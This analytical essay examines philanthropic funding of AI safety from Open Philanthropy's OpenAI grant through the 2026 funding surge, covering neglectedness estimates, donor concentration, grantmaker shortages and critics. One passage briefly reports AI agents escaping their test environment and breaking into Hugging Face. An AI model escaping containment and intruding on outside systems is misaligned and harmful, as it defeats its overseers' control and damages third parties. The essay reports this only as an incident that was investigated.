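Later that year, effective altruists tried to quantify the trade-off in an online discussion, *What did AI Safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs lead to?* (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence). One commenter, Nick Laing, worried that the grant could have done net harm even if it contributed only 0.001 per cent to speeding up the race. Another answered that a race 0.001 per cent faster would be worthwhile if OpenAI became 5 per cent more focused on alignment, but suspected that the real speed-up was much larger. If dangerous AI would otherwise have taken 20 years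 to arrive, a 0.001 per cent speed-up would bring it forward by less than two hours. Laing replied that a speed-up of 0.1 per cent, or about a week, might do more harm than the extra focus did good, but that a decent counterargument could change his mind.

They were guessing, and the largest effect may not have come from the money. The commenter who defended the grant thought that effective altruists who went to work at OpenAI had brought advanced AI forward by six months to three years. The grant did not lead most of them to take those jobs, though it may have made the jobs look more respectable.

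The influence that Open Philanthropy bought at OpenAI was easily lost. In 2021 Karnofsky left the board and Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy analyst, joined it. In November 2023 she and three other directors dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, Altman returned within days, and Toner lost her seat. A defender of the grant can argue that the directors used a valuable position badly, while a critic can argue that the position never carried much power against a company's staff and investors. Open Philanthropy was right in 2017 that OpenAI would become extraordinarily important, but nobody has shown whether the grant made the company safer.

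Two OpenAI researchers, Amodei and Paul Christiano, had advised on the decision. Open Philanthropy disclosed that both were its technical advisers and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister. These ties make the worry about an echo chamber more concrete, though they don't show that the grant was a mistake.

### Adding up the money

People who estimated total spending on AI safety in these years counted different things:

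| Year | Estimate | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | About $9 million | Total spending on AI safety, by the Centre for Effective Altruism's estimate |
| 2019 | About $40 million | Money from effective altruists, which 80,000 Hours estimated from Open Philanthropy's grants |
| 2020 | $10 million to $50 million | Spending aimed at existential risk from AI, by Ord's estimate |
| 2022 | About $115 million | Grants from four funds: Open Philanthropy ($73 million), the FTX Future Fund ($32 million), the Survival and Flourishing Fund ($7 million) and the Long-Term Future Fund ($5 million, less what came from Open Philanthropy) |

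The figure for 2017 is smaller than the $10 million a year that Open Philanthropy promised OpenAI, so it can't include all of that money. Whether it should is debatable, since most of OpenAI's work had nothing to do with safety. The figure for 2022 leaves out AI companies' own safety teams, government grants and individual donors. It also counts the whole of a multi-year grant in the year it was awarded. In 2021, for example, Open Philanthropy gave about $11 million to a centre at Berkeley for the next five years, so its total for that year includes money meant for later years.

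Even so, the growth is too large to be explained by the definitions. If spending rose from $9 million to $115 million and returns were logarithmic, a dollar given in 2022 produced about one-thirteenth as much progress as one given in 2017. On 80,000 Hours' scale, the field's neglectedness score would have fallen from about 8 to about 6. A donor would need another reason to give as eagerly in 2022 as in 2017, such as a belief that the danger had grown or that researchers had found better projects.

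Ord gave his range in *The Precipice* (2020), a book on existential risk for general readers. The book makes the same kind of comparison that Bostrom made in 2002, but with money in place of scholarship. Besides the comparison with ice cream, Ord notes that the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons, has an annual budget of $1.4 million, less than that of an average McDonald's restaurant.

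The world spends about $60 billion a year on ice cream, so the top of Ord's range for AI would pay for less than eight hours of the world's ice cream consumption. Climate finance alone is many times larger than the ice cream market, so the comparison is sound only for spending intended to reduce existential risk, which is what Ord meant. Ice cream is also a poor standard for how much to spend, because people buy it for themselves, while they can benefit from spending on survival without contributing. This free riding would produce a gap like this even if the right amount to spend on survival were modest.

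The comparison with a restaurant is better evidence because, like Morrison's remark about asteroid hunters, it concerns something specific that anyone can check. The treaty also has no system of inspections to check whether its members are keeping their promises, and more money might pay for one if governments agreed to it. But the $1.4 million pays mainly for a small office and meetings, and is a poor guide to what countries spend on their own defences against disease.

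Neither comparison can have influenced the large funders' decisions of 2015 to 2017, because the book came later. The comparisons may still have persuaded readers to give or to change careers.

### Tallinn's fund and FTX's

Tallinn, who had supported the Singularity Institute when it had the least money, began giving through the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2019. By 2023 the fund had directed about $30 million to AI safety. To choose grants, several advisers each draw a curve for every applicant, showing how valuable the next dollar would be at each level of funding. Software then allocates each adviser's share of the budget, always giving the next dollar to the applicant for whom that adviser rates it most valuable. The process includes no separate judgement of how neglected a cause is.

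This method applies the idea of marginal returns to single organisations. A charity with one urgent vacancy might get a curve that starts high and drops steeply after $150,000, even if the rest of its field has no money. Neglect still matters, because an adviser who expects other donors to fill the vacancy should draw a lower curve. But the method needs applicants to compare, so it works better for a field that already has organisations than for starting a new field.

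The FTX Future Fund had far more money but lasted less than a year. Sam Bankman-Fried and his colleagues at the cryptocurrency exchange FTX launched it in February 2022 and planned to give away at least $100 million that year to improve humanity's long-term prospects. By August it had committed about $32 million to AI safety, including $5 million to Ought, which was building an AI research assistant, and $1.5 million for theoretical work at Cornell. It accepted about 4 per cent of applications.

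The fund's staff seem to have given most weight to importance and timing. In September 2022 they offered prizes of up to $1.5 million for arguments that would change their minds about how soon advanced AI would arrive and how likely it was to cause an existential catastrophe, but no prize for showing that AI safety already had enough money. They evidently thought the answers on timing and risk could redirect a great deal of money.

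FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, the day after the fund's staff resigned. A jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of defrauding FTX's customers. Many people who had received grants in the three months before the bankruptcy had to return them, and others never received the money the fund had promised.

Donors who judged the field's neglectedness by its grants in summer 2022 counted money that was about to disappear. Without the Future Fund's $32 million, the total for 2022 drops from about $115 million to $83 million. If returns are logarithmic, each remaining dollar does about 1.4 times as much good as it had seemed to. The fund's collapse probably did more damage than these figures show, because a researcher who has left a job for a two-year grant can't easily wait for another donor to notice the gap.

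### A field with few donors

Carla Zoe Cremer, then at the Future of Humanity Institute, and Luke Kemp, at CSER, had already warned about the field's dependence on a few rich people. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp 2021) lists the main sources of money as Musk, Tallinn, the cryptocurrency founder Vitalik Buterin, and Moskovitz and Tuna through Open Philanthropy. By December 2021 Open Philanthropy had given $196 million for work on AI risk, $99 million for biosecurity and $37 million for other projects on global catastrophic risks, though not all the AI money was for work on existential risk.

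Cremer and Kemp object that the donors often also have advisory roles, and that many share an outlook with the most influential scholars. This outlook, which they call the "techno-utopian approach", combines the hope that technology will turn humans into something better, the view that more happy lives make a better world, and a duty to put the far future first. They consider this set of beliefs rare and think it risky to let a small minority decide which dangers to humanity count, though they grant that being unusual does not make the beliefs wrong.

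Cremer and Kemp's best example of narrow thinking is that writers on existential risk often propose banning dangerous experiments on viruses, but tend to answer the danger of AI with more research on building it safely. They suspect this is because the future these writers want includes advanced AI but not engineered viruses. Open Philanthropy, the largest funder, fit this pattern. In 2016 Karnofsky thought that regulating AI would probably be unhelpful or even counterproductive at that stage, and a year later Open Philanthropy was paying a company to develop it.

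However, the similarity between the donors' views and the scholars' does not show that the money caused it. Donors may have funded people who already agreed with them. There is also an ordinary explanation for the difference between viruses and AI. A few laboratories do the dangerous experiments on viruses, while large companies expect to make fortunes from AI and would resist a ban.

The literature is also broader than the funding. Jehn and colleagues found almost as many papers on climate change as on AI, although donors in this circle gave climate change much less attention. Governments and other foundations also pay for climate research. If donors' tastes do narrow research, the effect should be strongest on subjects that nobody else will fund, which are the subjects that score highest on the neglectedness criterion.

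Defenders can also point out that the donors supported a range of work. The 37 projects funded in 2015, which a panel of experts chose, included studies of autonomous weapons and the economic effects of AI. Open Philanthropy funded MIRI's research despite having doubts about it. Cremer and Kemp worked at institutes partly funded by this money. When their paper came out, though, Cremer wrote that they had lost friends and collaborators in arguments that included whether publishing it would cost them and their institutes future funding. Even if no donor would have punished them, such a worry can keep scholars quiet, and they would have had less reason for it in a field with a dozen unrelated funders.

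The most practical reply is that somebody had to fund this research first. Governments were paying for almost none of it, and a field with three donors can study more than a field with none. This is a good defence of the early grants, but a weaker one of relying on a few donors once the field has grown, because a mistake by one of them can easily go uncorrected.

If three donors each have a 30 per cent chance of wrongly rejecting a good project and judge it independently, all three will reject it about 3 per cent of the time. If they all rely on the same adviser, all three will reject it 30 per cent of the time. The funders of these years were neither fully independent nor all reliant on one adviser. Nick Beckstead handled Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to MIRI and then ran the FTX Future Fund. Daniel Dewey had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute and the Future of Life Institute before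 he joined Open Philanthropy. The Long-Term Future Fund, which made small grants to people who might have looked like poor bets to a large foundation, got about 40 per cent of its money from Open Philanthropy in 2022.

After the Future Fund collapsed, Open Philanthropy accounted for nearly nine-tenths of what remained of that year's total. It had already raised the issue of its share when explaining its earlier grant to OpenAI, writing that it was comfortable with how much of OpenAI's funding it provided, but less so for its other grantees in the field.

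## Money for AI safety from 2023 to 2026

After the FTX Future Fund collapsed, AI safety depended mainly on Open Philanthropy, which had too few grantmakers. Peter Favaloro, who made grants for technical research there, wrote in early 2025 that this shortage had held back grants in his area for a year or two. His team had also looked for good projects it was missing and found surprisingly few that were both excellent and ready to start. The field had little money in those years partly because its main funder could not spend faster.

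### From $168 million to $1 billion

Spending then grew very quickly. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives the sums that Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has committed since 2024. "Fieldbuilding" mostly means training people and helping organisations start.

| Year | Technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding | Biosecurity |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $168 million | $30 million |
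| 2025 | $351 million | $65 million |
| 2026 | Over $1 billion expected | Over $150 million by September |

In August 2026, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to AI work, slightly more than in all of 2025. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million for a new alignment research organisation called Resolution, nearly equals its total for 2024.

These are commitments, and some of the money will take years to arrive. Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may be working against their users, will get more than $70 million over two years. Epoch AI, which tracks the progress of AI, will get $68 million over three years. If the average grant lasts two years, $1 billion of commitments pays for about $500 million of work a year.

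Outsiders can so far check only part of the $1 billion, so it is best treated as the funder's own forecast. At the start of November, Coefficient Giving's public database listed about $287 million of grants for 2026 in the two funds that cover AI. The database is incomplete, since it leaves out the grant to Resolution.

### Adding the other funders

The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) from Manifund, a platform that lets donors back individual projects, lists the main philanthropic funders as of 1 November. Many of its numbers are best guesses based on public information.

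| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Lightcone Commons | None | $45 million |
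| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | About $15 million | $40 million |
| Five smaller funders | About $17 million | $53 million |
| Sum | About $566 million | About $1.85 billion |

The sums count some dollars twice. For example, Coefficient Giving supports BlueDot Impact, one of the smaller funders, which also makes grants. Manifund thinks such overlaps do not change the overall picture. This is probably right, because removing Lightcone Commons, the Tactical Opportunities Fund and all five smaller funders would lower the 2026 figure by only about 7 per cent.

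A bigger problem is that some of the money in the second column is only hoped for. An earlier version of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* forecast $350 million from Longview, which advises wealthy donors. The later figure of $200 million comes from a recruitment page that Longview has since taken down. By November, the OpenAI Foundation had not published a list of its grants in this area. Without these two funders, the total for 2026 is about $1.4 billion. The Navigation Fund once announced $20 million a year for AI safety, but according to Manifund the money seems never to have materialised.

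Some of the money also goes to other causes. Manifund lists the Survival and Flourishing Fund's whole $35 million for 2025, but *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* finds that only about $29 million went to AI. Macroscopic's $100 million is an upper limit that covers all its interests, including animal welfare.

Governments and companies also fund AI safety, in smaller sums that are public and larger ones that are hard to estimate. The UK's AI Security Institute runs a fund of over £27 million for alignment research, with contributions from Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and several philanthropies. In the United States, two government research agencies run the AI Forge programme, which offers universities awards of about $1.5 million for a year's work. The chipmaker Nvidia has promised British researchers computing time that it values at $250 million over five years. The main AI companies also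 employ safety researchers, whose salaries and computing costs are not in Manifund's table.

The number of people working on AI safety has grown more slowly than philanthropic money for it, at least tenfold compared with more than a hundredfold. Wiblin counted fewer than 100 people working on AI safety in 2017, while 80,000 Hours' more recent estimate is about 1,000 working on alignment and control.

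### What Anthropic and OpenAI have promised

Far larger sums may follow. Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, distinguishes several pools of charitable money that the sale could release. The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, owns about 26 per cent of that company, a stake that Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, values at about $130 billion.

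| Source | Promise | What has happened so far |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | 5 per cent of the company's shares, worth about $74 billion on 23 November | Anthropic has transferred the shares but announced no timetable for spending |
| Anthropic's employees | Shares that they have pledged and shares that the company will add, together about $70 billion at the same price | Most cannot sell or give away the bulk of their shares until spring 2027 |
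| Anthropic's seven co-founders | 80 per cent of their shares, worth $112 billion at the price of the first sale | They have not settled the amounts, dates or recipients |
| OpenAI Foundation | $815 million in announced commitments for all its programmes | It had paid out nearly $200 million by late September |

Anthropic's filing describes the co-founders' pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. Their value also changes with the share price. In late October, Sataua (2026) used the latest private share price to value them in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*. A month later, the pledges were worth about 40 per cent more because the share price had risen.

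It is unclear how much of this will go to AI safety. Anthropic says that most of its safety research will continue inside the company, and that the new fund is for other kinds of giving, such as helping people whose jobs AI affects. The first $500,000 of a separate $50 million commitment to charities around San Francisco went to a food bank, a winter shelter, a toy programme and another local charity. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that the US Treasury Secretary said at least one co-founder would soon give to a savings scheme for American children. Charities working on global poverty and animal welfare are also preparing for donations from employees.

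Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated in May that donors connected with Anthropic and OpenAI would have about $370 billion to give. If they gave a tenth of it each year, and only a tenth of that went to AI safety, the field would still gain $3.7 billion a year, twice Manifund's total for 2026.

### What an extra dollar does now

If returns are logarithmic, the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to the money already in the field. A rise from $168 million to $1 billion therefore cuts that value to about a sixth. Manifund's totals, which cover more funders, imply that it fell to less than a third of its 2025 level by 2026.

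The value of an extra dollar falls less if earlier work stays useful, because the relevant figure is then total spending so far. Manifund's Trace database lists $3.5 billion of AI safety funding since 2007. If $1 billion of this arrived in 2026, the running total rose from $2.5 billion to $3.5 billion, and the value of an extra dollar fell by about 29 per cent over the year. The running total is the better measure for discoveries that last, such as a general method for reading what goes on inside an AI system, and the yearly figure for work that people have to repeat for each new system, such as testing it for dangerous abilities.

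A field with $1 billion a year scores 4 for neglectedness on 80,000 Hours' scale, compared with the 8 that Wiblin gave AI safety in 2017. If his other two scores still held, the cost of saving a life in expectation would have risen a hundredfold, from about $4.50 to about $450. That is still far below the roughly $3,000 that GiveWell's best charities need to save a child, so by this method AI safety would remain the better place to give.

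AI safety still looks like a better use of the donor's money than GiveWell's charities only because Wiblin guessed that doubling spending on it would remove 1 per cent of the risk. If doubling it from $1 billion removed only a tenth of 1 per cent, saving a life would cost about $4,500, and the donor should prefer GiveWell's charities. A tenfold error in the guess would hardly have mattered in 2017, when the field was much more neglected.

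Donors who have increased their giving can reply that the stakes or the tractability have risen. With six times as much money in the field as in 2024, the product of the two would also have to be six times as high for an extra dollar to be as valuable as it was then. Coefficient Giving says that many experts now expect transformative AI sooner, perhaps within a few years. A donor whose estimate of the chance that it arrives in the next five years has risen from 10 to 50 per cent can account for a fivefold increase, at least for work that helps within those five years. But if transformative AI arrives sooner, research has less time to produce results, so slow projects are less valuable.

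There is also some evidence on tractability. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI asked Redwood Research and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. Redwood's chief scientist and two METR researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices (The Next Web, *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*). Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, said in an interview that such organisations would not exist without philanthropy (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). Donors in 2015 could not have paid for an investigation like this, because no such system existed. Still, the investigation explains one incident, and nobody knows how much it lowers the chance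 of a catastrophe.

### The comparison with the industry

Another reply is that funding for AI safety remains tiny compared with investment in the AI industry. The largest technology companies invest hundreds of billions of dollars a year in AI, so even $1.85 billion is less than 1 per cent of that. Anthropic's share sale alone raised $81.3 billion, about 44 times the $1.85 billion.

This comparison is less relevant to a donor than it looks. Suppose that what matters is how well safety work keeps up with the industry, so that progress is *k* ln(*R*/*C*), where *R* is spending on safety, *C* is the industry's investment and *k* is a constant. Because

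*k* ln(*R*/*C*) = *k* ln(*R*) − *k* ln(*C*),

a tenfold rise in *C* leaves the world less safe, but it has no effect on the value of an extra dollar for safety, which is still *k*/*R*. Higher salaries work in the same way. If researchers cost twice as much, each budget buys half the work, but the next dollar still adds *k*/*R*.

The industry's investment affects the stakes, since more investment may bring dangerous systems sooner. That effect belongs under importance, and a donor who also counts it under neglectedness counts it twice. The ratio of safety spending to industry spending would be a better measure of neglect if safety needed some minimum share of the industry's budget to work at all. For example, suppose testers must check every new system before its release, and missing one is enough for a disaster. Returns might then rise until there were enough testers, and a field far below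 that level would need a large increase before it achieved much.

Comparing the field with the industry makes more sense for deciding how much the world should spend in total. The National Bureau of Economic Research version of Jones's paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, offers a simple yardstick. Americans should be willing to pay about 5 per cent of GDP a year, or roughly $1.4 trillion, for two decades to avoid a 1 per cent risk of death.

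It would be worth paying $1.4 trillion a year to remove the whole risk, and donors are giving almost nothing by comparison. If the spending removed only a thousandth of the risk, Americans should pay about $1.4 billion a year, which is close to what donors now expect to give. The case that the field is still badly underfunded therefore depends on how much good the research does, as it did in Salamon's calculation.

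Coefficient Giving still uses neglect as a criterion, but increasingly to choose among problems within AI safety. It says it wants progress on the "most important and neglected problems" in preparing for transformative AI. Berger also still uses the criterion to choose between causes, and says that Coefficient Giving does not spend more on American democracy partly because that cause is less neglected. The Astralis Foundation concentrates on AI safety in Asia and Europe. A field with $1.85 billion can easily contain questions that nobody is studying, and donors who look for them avoid much of the field's diminishing returns.

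### A shortage of grantmakers

The complaint now is often that there are too few people. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Julian Hazell (2026) guessed that only 30 to 60 people in the world decided on grants for AI safety. If they had to give away $1 billion a year, each would be responsible for $17 million to $33 million. Coefficient Giving says that a lack of staff time is the main thing keeping it from doing more.

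It has responded partly by deciding faster. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. A $10 million grant to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman start an institute went through 12 days after the first conversation. This saves time but gives staff less chance to catch mistakes, and Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI shows that a large grant can be controversial for years.

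Muehlhauser, who now works at Coefficient Giving, argued in the spring of 2026 that a new grantmaker would probably move over $30 million in the first year. Without that person, he wrote, the money would usually go unspent for another year. The benefit of hiring someone is then that the money is spent a year sooner. If waiting a year makes a dollar 20 per cent less useful, the new grantmaker's first year is worth about $6 million of immediate grants, which is still much more than one salary.

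The blogger Scott Alexander doubted that grantmakers were so hard to find. He could name five organisations he thought could use an extra $10 million well. He also pointed out that the Survival and Flourishing Fund hires people, sometimes including him, for a month or two, and that they allocate millions of dollars using common-sense judgments. He argued that Coefficient Giving could do the same if this works, and that the Survival and Flourishing Fund ought to stop if it does harm.

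Muehlhauser gave several reasons why good organisations might still lack money. Some want to depend less on Coefficient Giving, and some are waiting for it to reassess their plans. Others could do good with more money, but not enough to meet its standard. He added that his team spends much of its time working out what the field lacks and finding somebody to start it, which takes far longer than judging an application.

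These answers explain why the two funders work differently, but they also partly support Alexander's point. If organisations have useful work that falls below Coefficient Giving's standard, a donor with a lower standard could fund it. In that case, the shortage of grantmakers limits how quickly Coefficient Giving can find excellent projects, but doesn't stop other donors from funding merely good ones.

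Funding rounds for small projects offer some evidence that money is still short. A fund called grantmaking.ai had $1 million to distribute in 2026 and received 581 applications. Its reviewers endorsed 91 of them, and it funded 33. An endorsement is easier to get than a grant from Coefficient Giving, but dozens of endorsed projects got nothing in that round. The Corrigibility Research Fund, which supports work on AI systems that accept correction, funded eight of more than 100 applicants in its first round.

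One would also expect a shortage of people from the way the field has grown. An 80,000 Hours staff member suggested a square-root rule for combining money and talent, under which an extra worker is worth as much as an extra *M*/*T* dollars, where *M* is the field's money and *T* is the number of workers. That was about $100,000 in 2017, when the field had $10 million and 100 people, and is about $1.85 million now, with $1.85 billion and 1,000 people. These inputs are rough, especially because some of the 1,000 work for companies, but the increase is large enough that it would remain even if they were quite inaccurate.

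Donors again face the question that Karnofsky asked the Singularity Institute in 2011, about what it would do with more money. Giving more to a funder that can't spend what it has will achieve little for now, but the same money may achieve much more if it pays for a researcher's training or for a project that the large funders have rejected or not yet reached.

### Political work and giving early

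Some people in the field think money is shortest in political advocacy. American private foundations are barred from funding election campaigns and can support lobbying only within narrow limits. Tuna and Moskovitz give mostly through such a foundation. An individual donor can give to political groups without these restrictions, and might do more good that way than by adding to a research budget that Coefficient Giving would have covered.

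The argument from neglect was stronger in the spring of 2026 than it is now. Anthropic has given $40 million this year to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. In October, *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reported on the growth of such spending before the midterm elections. This growth doesn't show that the advocates have enough money, because the value of money in an election depends on how much the other side spends.

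Others urge donors to give before the money from Anthropic arrives. Coefficient Giving argues that organisations need time to hire and plan, so money today is worth more than money in two years. Giving early also makes sense if returns are logarithmic. In that case, if the field's budget grew from $1.85 billion to $5.55 billion by 2028, a dollar given now would be worth three given then.

But the new money might not come. If there is an even chance that it does, and the budget stays the same if it doesn't, a dollar given in 2028 is worth on average two-thirds of a dollar given now. Giving now is then better unless investing the money would earn at least 50 per cent in two years. This assumes that somebody can spend the dollar well today, which is doubtful in some parts of the field because grantmakers are scarce.

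Recipients face a different risk than donors do. An organisation that doubles its staff because it expects a windfall will have to dismiss people if share prices fall or the donors choose other causes. Researchers who had relied on FTX's promises faced this problem in 2022. Founders can reduce the risk by using pledges only to make plans and hiring only with money they have received.

### Critics of the money

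Some people think AI safety has too much money, while donors argue about whether it has enough. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies how the media cover technology, has added up the field's grants for several years. In Techdirt's *2023*, a review of that year's alarm about AI, she counted half a billion dollars since 2014. Most of it came from Open Philanthropy, and the rest from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the FTX Future Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund. She got the figures from the funders' websites and public lists of donations, and left out grants on AI's effects on jobs, privacy and fairness.

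By November 2025, Weiss-Blatt's total had passed $1 billion. David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, had also cited her research when he claimed that the public's distrust of AI had been manufactured (Fortune, 2025). She had documented hundreds of groups that wanted strict regulation or a halt to advanced AI, and had traced much of their money to a few donors, including Moskovitz, Tallinn, Buterin and Bankman-Fried.

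Her totals are plausible, and the field's own records now show larger ones. She is also right that a few people supply most of the money, which Cremer and Kemp had complained about from inside the field. But a total over many years for all kinds of work is weak evidence of how much anyone spent on persuading the public. Resolution, for example, will use Coefficient Giving's $160 million for research. To show that donors had manufactured the public's distrust, Sacks would need evidence that campaigns funded by this money made people more worried. People can also worry about AI because of their jobs, or because the heads of AI companies repeatedly say it is dangerous.

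The Trump administration has also attacked effective altruism. After Anthropic announced its fund, Taylor Budowich, a former White House official, circulated a 2010 remark in which Amodei called an adult's death "perhaps 2 or 3 times worse than an infant's death". Many people find such comparisons repellent, though health officials have to make similar ones when they decide which treatments to fund. The remark has no bearing on whether AI is dangerous or whether research would make it safer.

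Critics on the left object to who gets the money. In *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, Torres (2026) expects the share sale to send billions of dollars to a movement he considers a dangerous cult, and describes Bankman-Fried as its product. Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) criticizes the movement for increasingly giving its money to other effective altruists. Some of this is hard to avoid in a small field, where the experts know each other. It becomes a problem when recruiters mostly train more recruiters, or when funders count money that has passed between them as evidence of progress.

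In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Nicolas Kayser-Bril (2026) compares AI companies with the tobacco industry. Cigarette makers answered evidence of harm by calling for more research, whereas he argues that AI companies flood the debate with possible future dangers. Sacks thinks that fear of AI is a campaign against the industry, but Kayser-Bril thinks that it helps the industry escape regulation.

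Kayser-Bril's view is a problem for the argument from neglect, which relies on nobody being able to profit from making humanity safer. If companies profit from paying for talk about existential risk, or from research that makes their products more reliable, they will fund those things without donors' help. Philanthropists should then prefer work that the companies have reason to avoid, such as investigating their accidents or designing rules that would slow them down.

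Donors whose wealth comes from AI companies may be reluctant to fund work that would restrain those companies. An Anthropic employee who believes that Anthropic makes the world safer will probably favour technical research over a campaign to stop the company from building more powerful systems. Some funders have taken precautions. Astralis accepts no money from the major AI companies or their employees. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, and according to a spokesperson, he and Tuna moved that stake into a non-profit in 2025 so that they would not profit from it personally. Coefficient Giving now donates the shares from its investments in AI companies to the Against Malaria Foundation by default. These steps remove a direct financial interest, but friendships and shared opinions may still influence what funders support.

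The Next Web also raises the concern that the budget for checking AI companies will come to depend on their share prices. Most of the money still comes from Moskovitz and Tuna's Facebook fortune. If Anthropic's shareholders become the main donors, a crash would shrink their gifts just when, in The Next Web's view, the case for scrutiny grows stronger. Whether the case grows stronger would depend on why shares fell. If AI had stopped improving, the danger would probably shrink too, but if an AI system had caused a disaster, the field would lose money when it most needed it. Donors can partly protect against this by selling their shares once they are allowed to and holding the money in something unrelated to AI.
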